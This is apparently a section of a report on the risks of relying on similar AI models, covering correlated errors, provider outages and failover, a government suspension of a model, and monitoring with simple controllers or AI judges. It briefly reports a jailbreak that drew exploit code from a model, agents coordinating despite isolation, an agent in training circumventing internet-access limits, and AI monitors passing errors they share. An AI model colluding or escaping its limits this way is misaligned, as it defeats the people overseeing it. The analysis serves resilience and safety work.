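Suppose n models each estimate a number, such as a ship's arrival time, and a firm averages the estimates. If every model's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is that of one model multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent models the multiplier would be 1/n. The n models are therefore worth

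n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five models count as 5/3, or about 1.7. Buying more of them would help little, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

The formula also assumes that the firm weights every model equally, and it covers only the part of the error that varies from case to case. If all five models predict ship arrivals two hours too early, their average will also be two hours too early.

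It doesn't apply directly to decisions that are simply right or wrong. If two models each err a fraction p of the time and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong p² + ρp(1 − p) of the time. The two invented schedulers each made 50 errors an hour and shared 16 of them. Their correlation was only about 0.32, yet they made 64 times as many joint errors as independent schedulers would. When errors are rare, even a modest correlation can remove most of the benefit a buyer expected from a second model.

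Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, after the outcomes were known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The formula above gives 1.2, and however many models with that correlation are used, they can't be worth more than 1.3.

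However, the 0.77 correlation is weak evidence that the models share flaws. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two models always forecast about 50%, give or take a few points at random. Both errors would be close to −0.5 whenever the event happened and +0.5 whenever it didn't, so they would correlate almost perfectly even though neither model had a systematic fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

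Spiro also tested whether such errors pass from models to people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and checked whether the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers. They did, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, he found no statistically significant influence from the models. The test could have missed a real influence, since it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also an unusually skilled group, whose combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

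The models may instead have learned their biases from human writing. Across five topics, the pattern of human errors before ChatGPT closely resembled the models' pattern, but five topics are too few to settle the question.

### How a better shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Sharing a model can lead to worse outcomes even when the model is working normally. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own reviewers or an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's reviewers. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and the firm that hires second takes the next name on it.

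An invented example shows what can go wrong. One applicant is outstanding and several others are equally ordinary. Each firm's reviewers rank the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, they rank her last. The two firms' reviewers err independently of each other and of the algorithm.

| Choice of method | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm hires her |
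|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 37.5% | 75% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its reviewers | 52.5% with the algorithm, 32.5% with reviewers | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 70% |

Choosing the algorithm raises a firm's chances from 37.5% to 52.5% if the other firm doesn't use it, and from 32.5% to 35% if the other firm does. Both firms therefore choose it, and each ends up with a 35% chance, lower than the 37.5% it would have had if neither used it. When the shared algorithm overlooks the best applicant, neither firm has a separate assessment that might find her.

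Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under a wide range of assumptions about how rankings go wrong. Their examples suggest the loss can be small. In one case with three firms, each firm's hire was worth 0.551 on average with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In a case with two firms, the combined loss was about 4%. In one standard model of ranking, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one example with 15 applicants, a firm does better using the same ranking as its rival than using an equally accurate independent one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

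The loss to employers from sharing one algorithm can be much larger when there are many of them. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that if many firms judge applicants independently and very large misjudgements are rare enough, the firms together hire almost exactly the best people. An applicant whom one firm underrates can be hired by another that judges them more accurately. If all the firms use the same algorithm, adding more firms does not correct its mistakes.

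Peng and Garg find that a shared algorithm has some advantages for applicants. The people it rates highly get offers from many firms and can pick their favourite, so more applicants get their first choice. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes which applicants go without a job but not how many. The applicants who lose most are strong candidates whom the algorithm underrates.

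In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested whether different language models turn away the same people. They compared 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. They found that the models were similar, but people were rarely shut out everywhere with no recourse.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues is less reassuring. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked its quarter at random and 75% if all the firms had used the same model. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and applicants are more likely to be rejected everywhere when each firm rejects three-quarters of them.

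All of this concerns competition for scarce people or jobs. It carries over to freight only where firms compete for something equally scarce, such as the last refrigerated truck before a holiday. If two firms' schedulers make the same kind of mistake on unrelated shipments, neither firm's loss makes the other's worse.

### Copies of one model

If identical copies of a model always make the same errors, ρ is 1 and the effective number of models is 1, however many copies there are. In practice copies can differ a little, because a language model's output is usually partly random and firms give the copies different instructions. Gorecki and Hardt found that changing the prompt produced some variety in one model's predictions. Asking the same model twice may therefore catch a random error, but it won't catch something false that every copy has learned.

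*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that shared failure among similar models can look exactly like successful checking. Five copies of the freight scheduler might all send a ship to a closed port, and a supervisor would see them all agree. The explainer recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign when the case is ambiguous or new.

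The same explainer says that one malicious prompt could make every agent in such a system fail at once. This is very likely if the agents are identical copies, since text that makes one fail will usually make the others fail if they receive it in the same form. It is less clear how often one attack works on models from several companies, and Gradient Institute gives no measurements. A buyer should not assume that an attack that worked on one company's model will work on another's, or that it won't.

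The formulas for correlated errors also assume that the models do not communicate. But METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had acted together.

### What a second model protects against, and how to test it

A model from a second company protects well against failures that begin inside the first company, such as an outage, a faulty update or the withdrawal of a model. This holds only if the two models don't share a cloud or login service, since one fault there could stop both (a common-cause failure). Someone who compares the two models' answers can also catch mistakes that only the first makes.

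A second AI model offers much less protection when both models receive the same false information, such as a port's data feed that lists a closed berth as open, or when they face a situation that neither model's training covered. Using the second model to judge the first doesn't remove the problem, because a judge tends to approve wrong answers that it would have given itself.

A buyer can measure how much two models' errors overlap on its own work. Both models answer a large set of past cases with known right answers, without seeing each other's output. The buyer then calculates the share of the first model's errors that the second model also makes.

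Suppose, continuing the invented freight example, that the buyer tests both schedulers on 20,000 past bookings. Each gets 100 wrong. They both get the same 32 bookings wrong, and on 20 of those they choose the same wrong ship. Comparing their answers would flag 80 of the first scheduler's 100 errors and miss 20. The second scheduler would be well worth having, but a firm that had assumed independence would expect to miss almost none.

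The buyer should run each model several times on every case. Tieman and Markou ran each model five times per question, which gave them up to 25 pairs of answers per question for each pair of models. This helped them distinguish steady shared mistakes from occasional slips. Reporting routine and awkward bookings separately also helps, since an average over mostly easy cases can hide a large overlap in mistakes on the hard ones. Whenever the models agree with each other but not with the recorded answer, a person should check the record, because it may be wrong.

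Past cases won't include disasters that haven't happened yet, so the buyer can test both models on invented ones, for example by closing a port in the test data, corrupting a feed that both models use, or hiding the same malicious instruction in a customer's message to each. The buyer will need to repeat the tests whenever either company updates its model, because an update can change how much the models' errors overlap even if each model's overall accuracy stays the same.

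## Switching to another provider when one fails or is withdrawn

A second AI model can protect a firm against its main provider's failure only if the firm can switch to it in time. The backup in the UK's flight-planning system took over at once because it was a copy of the primary. Another company's model isn't a copy, so the firm must move its instructions, records and access rights, and check that the new model does the job acceptably.

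How fast a firm must switch depends on how long the failure lasts. Of six ChatGPT disruptions in 2026 that OpenAI (2026) explained on its status page, four were over in less than two hours, and the shortest lasted about 40 minutes. A firm that needed two hours to switch would have gained nothing from switching in those four. But Anthropic's customers lost its Fable 5 model for almost three weeks in June 2026, so even a firm that took a week to rebuild its software around another model would have been running again almost two weeks sooner than one that waited.

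### Failover step by step

The firm's software first has to detect the fault, and the provider's own announcements may be incomplete. When Claude began to fail on 3 September 2026, Anthropic's first notice listed three models, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The full list, published 24 minutes later, had seven, including the older Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, according to Pulsetic's copy of the company's status updates, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A firm that relied on the first notice and switched to Opus 4.8 would have moved its work to another failing model.

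Error messages can mislead too. OpenAI later explained that during a fault on 2 June 2026, its systems wrongly rejected requests to Codex, its coding agent, with error code 429. That code means "too many requests", and software that receives it usually slows down and tries the same provider again. This is the right response when a customer has exceeded its quota, but during a provider's fault it only delays the switch to another provider. A detector that measures what share of requests succeed and how long they take doesn't depend on the provider's diagnosis.

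The next step is to redirect requests. Many firms use a gateway, a program that sits between their software and the AI providers and routes each request. The gateway has to adapt requests because providers use different formats and length limits. The firm also needs a contract with the backup provider and a quota big enough for all its work. A firm that normally sends the backup 5% of its requests may discover during an outage that its quota covers only 10% of them. The gateway is also a possible sole point of failure, especially if it runs on the same cloud as the main provider.

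Some requests will be half finished when the provider fails. If the invented freight scheduler ordered a truck but went down before recording the order, the backup would order a second one. Engineers prevent this by giving each booking a unique number, so that the trucking company's system can ignore a repeated order.

The backup then needs the information that the first model was working from. A language model remembers nothing from one request to the next unless software supplies it. Providers offer to store conversations, files and agents' working notes, but these become unavailable if the provider goes down, so a firm that wants to be able to switch has to keep its own copy elsewhere. Even then, some of the data may be useless to the new provider. Many firms search their documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An index built with one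 company's embeddings won't work with another's, so the firm has to build a second index in advance.

Permissions cause similar trouble. An agent that books trucks holds credentials for the trucking companies' systems, and the backup agent needs its own. Leaving the backup's credentials active all year gives thieves another target, so it is safer to keep them disabled until the gateway enables them during failover. Permissions can break even when the customer stays with the same provider. After the September outage, OpenAI warned that some people who control Codex remotely might have to pair their phones with it again.

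Testing the substitute model is the most important step for firms to complete before an outage. A firm may have spent months adjusting its prompts, the written instructions it gives a model, to suit one model. A sentence that stops that model from splitting shipments needlessly might stop another from splitting them at all. Models also differ in how they use tools, the outside programs that carry out their decisions. If the new model writes "3/9" where the booking program requires a full date, the program may reject the booking or send the truck in March instead of September.

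The firm's tests may also favour the old model. A test that compares answers word for word will fail a good substitute, and test cases collected from the old model's mistakes may miss the new model's. A fresh test needs to be fairly large. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The invented scheduler makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that a substitute is no worse, the firm would need about 600 cases without an error, or more if it allowed a few. People have to work out the right answers for those cases, which they can't do during an outage.

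Returning to the original provider means switching a second time, and the original may fail again. On 23 July 2026 a network fault at one of OpenAI's suppliers disrupted ChatGPT and other services. They recovered after about three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic protection against malicious traffic then disrupted them again, according to OpenAI. Two days later OpenAI's engineers restored service by undoing a faulty configuration change, but OpenAI reports that it then encountered a previously undetected bug in its deployment system, and users had a second period of errors. If the backup is working acceptably, the firm loses little by staying on it for another hour, then returning a few per cent of requests at a time. Before the original system makes new bookings, the firm also needs to update that system's records with every booking the backup made.

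### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all began to fail within about 80 minutes of one another. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) report what the companies said. Most of the times come from copies of the status pages, and all times below are Pacific.

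| Company | What failed | Began | Ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok on the web, phones and X, and its service for developers | 6:30 am | About 10:00 am | Outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| Anthropic | Seven Claude models | 6:26 am (first notice) | 9:16 am | "Infrastructure issue" |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:43 am | 8:17 am (fix for the routing error) | Routing error |

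Xinhua reports another period of errors at OpenAI after that fix, and according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), OpenAI did not mark its incident as resolved until 9:55.

SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "compute partners", the companies that use its computers. It didn't name them, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use it to answer requests from Claude's paying subscribers. Claude and Grok also began to fail within minutes of each other, so it is plausible that the Memphis outage caused Claude's, but neither company had confirmed this when Engadget and Xinhua reported.

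Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in its data centre directory (*Colossus 1*, 2026) that Anthropic's agreement covers all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. If so, Grok presumably runs on other machines, which complicates the explanation above. SpaceXAI has a newer site in the Memphis area, Colossus 2, and didn't say in its apology which building failed. One fault could have stopped both services only if it hit something the sites share, such as a power supply or a network, or if Grok still depended on some part of Colossus 1.

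Other possible common causes look weaker. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no downtime at their clouds that day. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

ITPro also relays a suggestion from users of X that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, and IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a machine-written summary of the incident, mentions users who saw error 404, "page not found", which suggests misdirected requests more than overloaded machines. The error code is weak evidence, because OpenAI's systems had sent the wrong one in June. Both explanations could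 be true. On 14 July a routing change at OpenAI had sent web traffic to a small part of the available machines and overloaded them, and extra users would have made a similar fault worse. A count of requests reaching ChatGPT between 6:30 and 7:43 would show whether there was a rush, but only OpenAI could supply it.

A firm that used Claude with ChatGPT as its backup had no working provider for part of the morning, whether or not the faults were linked. Switching to another Anthropic model was no safer, because Opus 4.8 was one of the last two models to recover. Claude Sonnet 5 wasn't among the seven models on the list, but it had a separate 22-minute incident the same day, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026).

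### How much spare capacity a switch needs

Any large failure could send a rush of users to the remaining providers, though that didn't necessarily happen on 3 September. Whether those providers could cope depends on how much spare capacity they keep.

Suppose N providers of equal size each use a fraction u of their capacity. When one fails and its customers spread evenly over the others, each remaining provider has to carry N × u/(N − 1). That stays within its capacity only if

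u ≤ (N − 1)/N

| Equal providers | Highest safe use | Spare capacity needed, as a share of normal demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 25% |

Three providers each running at 80% of capacity therefore cannot fully cover for each other. If one fails, the other two would have to run at 120%, so a sixth of all requests would go unserved.

Unequal shares make the problem harder. Suppose three providers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, with capacity in the same proportions. If the smallest fails, the load on the other two rises by a quarter, which they can handle if they normally run at 80% of capacity or less. If the largest fails, the load on the other two doubles, so they would have to normally keep half their machines idle. In general, the share of capacity that the remaining providers normally use can be at most one minus the failed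 provider's market share. The largest provider, whose failure would do the most damage, is therefore also the hardest for the others to replace.

In practice not everyone switches. If a fraction f of the failed provider's customers move, each of the others carries u × (1 + f/(N − 1)). With three equal providers at 80% of capacity, the remaining two can cope if no more than half of those customers move. Automatic failover could make this worse, because people who lose a chatbot may wait instead of switching, but thousands of gateways with the same settings would all switch within a minute.

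OpenAI has twice had too little headroom in its own systems. On 4 February 2026 its cloud supplier took one copy of a database offline for maintenance, and the remaining copies couldn't handle the extra load. At the worst point about 18% of requests to ChatGPT failed, according to OpenAI, which then promised more database capacity and better automatic routing between regions. On 19 July maintenance removed a copy of a database in one region, and the remaining capacity was again too small. OpenAI says its automatic failover didn't move enough traffic elsewhere, and engineers began moving it by hand about 38 minutes after the problem began. Customers shouldn't assume that rival providers have enough headroom to take on each other's traffic, since a company can misjudge the headroom even between copies of a database that it manages itself.

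Retrying failed requests adds to the load on the surviving providers. In an invented example, those providers can serve 100 requests a second, 120 new ones arrive each second, and every failed request is retried a second later. In the first second 20 fail, so 140 arrive in the next, then 160. By the sixth second the providers face 220 requests, more than twice what they can serve, although the number of new requests hasn't changed. OpenAI reports that automatic retries helped amplify an overload during an outage on 20 April 2026, when its system for checking users' logins had too little spare capacity.

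Engineers limit this damage by making software wait longer after each failed attempt and stop sending requests for a while when most of them fail. They can also ration the backup's capacity. If the freight scheduler's backup could handle only 4,000 of the 10,000 bookings an hour, the gateway should send it the bookings for fish and delay those for gravel. A firm can pay for reserved capacity at its backup provider, but the reservation protects it only if the provider hasn't promised the same machines to other customers who would need them on the same day.

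### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a model with more advanced cybersecurity abilities. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the US government ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Free Press Journal reports that the order took effect immediately, so customers had no notice period to move their work.

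The order did not cover American customers, but they lost access too. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by turning the models off for everyone. A legal restriction on some of a provider's customers can therefore cause a total outage if the provider can't tell which customers it covers.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed that this justified the order, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American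 use of export-control powers of its kind, so customers were unlikely to find a precedent for it in records of past outages.

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Opus 4.8 was probably the easiest substitute for most customers because they already had the contract, logins and request format, but they still had to check how it performed. If the hypothetical freight scheduler had depended on Fable 5 and had no substitute, it would have failed to make about 4.5 million assignments over the 19 days.

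The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic had added a classifier, a separate program that looks for prompts like those in the reported jailbreak, blocks them and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the jailbreak in more than 99% of tests. But according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, Anthropic also announced that some routine work, including coding and debugging, would go to Opus 4.8, the older model. A firm that returned to Fable 5 on 1 July therefore got a service that behaved differently from the one it had lost, and its old test results no longer applied.

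Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Mythos 5 returned only for a limited number of vetted American organisations. Customers of both models now know that they could lose access again at equally short notice.

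### Suppliers that answer to the same government

Opus 4.8 stayed available after the June order only because the order named two other models. An order against the whole company would have stopped it too. An older model from the same provider therefore protects a customer against only some legal orders, and the customer can't know in advance which kind will come.

Buying one model through several clouds gives no protection against an order of this type, because the order applies to the model itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5, and access through all three had to wait for the same permission. Using the three clouds would still have given a customer good protection against a fire in one company's data centre.

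An account with a second American developer would have helped in June, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still on sale. But Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A freight company in Hamburg with accounts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depends on the US government, and the June order was aimed at foreigners like its staff. Adding a European or Chinese supplier would reduce that dependence, but it would expose the company to orders from another government or a ban at home on using the foreign model.

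A government can take away the computers a model runs on, and so can the company that owns them. When SpaceXAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Musk wrote that his company reserved the right to reclaim the machines if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk. Anthropic's customers have no contract with SpaceXAI, and many may not know they depend on it.

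### Can anyone pause a model that nobody can do without?

Customers need to guard against a model's withdrawal, but withdrawing it is sometimes the safest thing to do, for instance when its developer finds that it breaks into other companies' systems. The more people depend on the model, the more disruption turning it off causes, and the more certain the developer or a government will want to be of the danger before doing so.

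Suppose, again with invented figures, that turning off the freight scheduler for a day would cost its customers $5 million without a backup and $500,000 with a tested one. Its engineers suspect a fault that would do $50 million of damage that day. On a simple comparison of expected costs, a pause is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 10% without a backup, or 1% with one. If the engineers put the chance at 5%, they should pause the scheduler only if customers have a backup. Being able to switch therefore improves safety as well as protecting against outages, because it justifies pausing a system on weaker evidence of a fault.

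Anthropic's objection to the June order shows how this pressure could work. The company didn't accept that a narrow jailbreak should lead to the recall of a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people. Its main complaint was that the evidence was weak, but it also cited the number of users, and that argument would have been stronger with more of them. The government went ahead anyway, so a large user base is not enough on its own to prevent a withdrawal. But Fable 5 was only three days old, so probably few firms had rebuilt their work around it, and its customers could fall back on Opus 4.8.

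OpenAI's pause of September 2026 is limited evidence against the argument, because it shows that a developer may stop before people come to depend on a model but leaves open whether it would do so afterwards. The company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and letting them use tools after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. A leading developer can evidently stop some of its most valuable work despite fierce competition. But the press understood this as a pause in training, which delays a future product without taking away one that customers rely on. The pause mainly set back OpenAI itself, which lost time. Switching off the model behind ChatGPT would have disrupted hospitals, shops and software companies, many of which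 would have asked for an exemption.

A safety pause achieves little if customers move to another model with the same dangerous ability. Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the vulnerabilities that had worried the government. If that was right, the suspension mostly moved the risk to other companies. The best substitute during a safety pause can do the customer's job but lacks the ability or fault that caused the pause, and an older, weaker model will often fit that description. Opus 4.8 was a reasonable substitute in June for that reason, but it was no help on the morning of 3 September, when it failed along with the newer models.

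### Open-weight models on a firm's own machines

A firm can avoid depending on a provider to keep a model available by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) for anyone to download and run. An outage at the developer doesn't affect a copy on the firm's own computers, and nobody can switch that copy off remotely. A government could still make it illegal to use, but the software wouldn't stop working when the ban took effect.

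Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about three months on average, and that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed by up to a year. Those estimates are old for this field and rest on general benchmarks, which may not resemble a firm's own work. A lag of a few months matters less for a backup than for a main system. If the scheduler already worked well a year ago, an open-weight model that has caught up with the models of that time may be good enough, provided it passes the firm's tests. A firm can't count on this for a task that only became possible with the newest model.

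The hardware is a bigger obstacle for many firms. Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop. At the common compression of half a byte per parameter, its weights need about 13.5 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, so its weights need about 500 gigabytes at the same compression. Running it requires a server with several AI accelerators, with additional memory for processing requests.

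Speed matters as much as memory. Suppose a laptop can generate 20 tokens (pieces of words) a second and each freight assignment takes 1,000 tokens. The laptop would then make 72 assignments an hour, hardly more than the 60 flight plans that NERL's staff could enter by hand, and the firm would need about 139 laptops to keep up with 10,000 bookings an hour. The laptop and freight figures are invented, and a server would be much faster because it works on many requests at once. But a demonstration on a laptop doesn't show that a model can handle the volume required of a backup. One laptop might still be enough to assign the medicines and the fish while everything else waited.

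A firm that can't justify an idle server could use it for overnight reports and testing, then drop that work in an emergency. Regular use also shows whether the server still works. Another option is to rent the open-weight model from two hosting companies. Because both run the same weights, the firm can use the same prompts and most of the same tests, as long as both hosts compress the model the same way and use the same settings. That makes failover between them much easier than between Claude and ChatGPT. However, the firm again risks having both services depend on the same cloud, and any flaw in the model will be present at both hosts.

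Local copies also remove a safeguard that closed models have. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, it could do so everywhere within hours. If researchers found a dangerous fault in an open-weight model, its developer could publish a warning and a corrected version, but each firm with a copy would have to install the correction or stop using the model. A firm that keeps such a backup therefore needs someone who follows those warnings and has the authority to turn the model off, because no provider or government can do that for the firm.

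## Independent monitors, automatic stops and staged updates

A monitor is a separate system that checks a coordinator's outputs or actions and can raise an alarm or block them. It is needed to catch failures such as a scheduler misrouting cargo while still running, because a backup that waits for the scheduler to stop responding would not take over. The simplest monitors apply fixed rules.

### The Simplex architecture

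Engineers can use a complex controller they cannot verify if they back it up with a simple, verified one. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in 2001. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision rule switches control to the simple one before the system crosses a safety limit.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later position paper by Sha, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then check whether the output is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct even if the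 fast program has bugs.

Most answers are harder to check than a sorted list. A flight computer may be unable to tell whether a command is correct, so Simplex rejects a command only if it might take the aircraft outside the range in which the simple controller can keep it stable. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747. Engineers understand those laws well after more than 25 years of use. The new controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the old one can handle.

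In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, Foo explains that Simplex, unlike N-version programming, depends more on having a simple and reliable core than on how much the versions differ.

The same design works for neural networks. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put AI controllers in charge of a small rover and a pendulum that must balance upright. They ran the simple controller and the monitor in an isolated part of the same computer, so that a fault or an attack on the AI's side could not reach them. For the pendulum, they could calculate the states from which the simple controller was sure to recover. The rover's surroundings were too varied for that, so they gave it a safety envelope, which can limit, for example, speed and distance from obstacles. *GURU* (2026) extends the pattern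 to a hierarchy of AI agents, with a rules engine that determines when verified software takes over. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) proposes a similar layer for AI-controlled telecom networks.

### What fixed rules catch in a freight plan

In the freight example, the simple controller could take containers in order of arrival and put each on the next scheduled ship or truck with room. That would waste space, but the program would be short enough to verify. The decision rule would check the AI scheduler's plans against limits that a computer can test exactly. The number of containers that leave a warehouse plus the number that remain must equal the number that came in. No ship can carry more than its capacity, no truck can be in two places at once, and frozen fish must travel in a refrigerated unit.

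The rule has to act before a plan breaks a limit. Suppose a cold store has room for 1,000 containers, 40 arrive every hour, and the simple controller can send out only 30. If extra trucks take ten hours to arrive, the store gains 100 containers while it waits, so the simple controller must take over by the time the store holds 900. If it takes over at 950, the store will overflow before the trucks arrive, even though the AI scheduler has not yet exceeded the limit.

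A plan can pass every one of these checks and still be bad, because no short list of checks defines a good freight plan the way two checks define a correctly sorted list. The scheduler might send insulin to a refrigerated warehouse with plenty of room but no patients nearby, or always leave one customer's cargo until last. It might send a ship to a port that closed this morning, and the check would miss this if it used the same outdated data feed. A thief's warehouse would pass too if a hijacker had added it to the list of valid addresses. A thousand assignments might each be sensible alone but together send so many trucks to one gate that none can get through.

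### When the monitor is another AI model

A firm might use a second AI model to look for plans that are legal but bad. Suppose the invented scheduler makes its usual 50 errors an hour and all of them pass the fixed checks. When the firm's engineers tested the second model on errors they had planted, such as swapped addresses, it missed 10% of them, so the firm expects five errors an hour to get through.

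But 15 of the scheduler's 50 errors occur in situations where both models are weak. The monitor misses 10% of the other 35 (3.5) and 90% of these 15 (13.5), so 17 errors an hour get through, more than three times as many as the firm expected. If the monitor caught all of the other 35, the total would fall only to 13.5, whereas halving its miss rate on the 15 would reduce the total to about 10.

The monitor also has to avoid flagging the 9,950 correct decisions. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 100 false alarms an hour alongside 33 real ones, so about three in four alarms would be false.

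The 15 is an invented number, and its real equivalent depends on how similar the two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, and CAPA corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

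Language models give each possible answer a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same answer if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if the models were equally accurate but independent, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong answers. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If observed agreement is 0.75, their CAPA score is about 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

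Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers that 39 models had written to 8,707 questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could be deserved, since an accurate judge will resemble models that answer accurately. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One version of the Chinese model Qwen judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

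Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The study is limited as evidence about monitors because it compared total scores and doesn't give the share of wrong answers that each judge passed. Goel and colleagues also say they did not establish that similarity causes the leniency.

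*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often an answer was right if a checking model had accepted it. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family of models, and least when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same bias in questions about medical images, where every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even though it was not told which model had written them.

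A better scheduler may also make errors that are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that strong models tend to reason consistently from an early mistake to a plausible wrong answer, while weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can detect.

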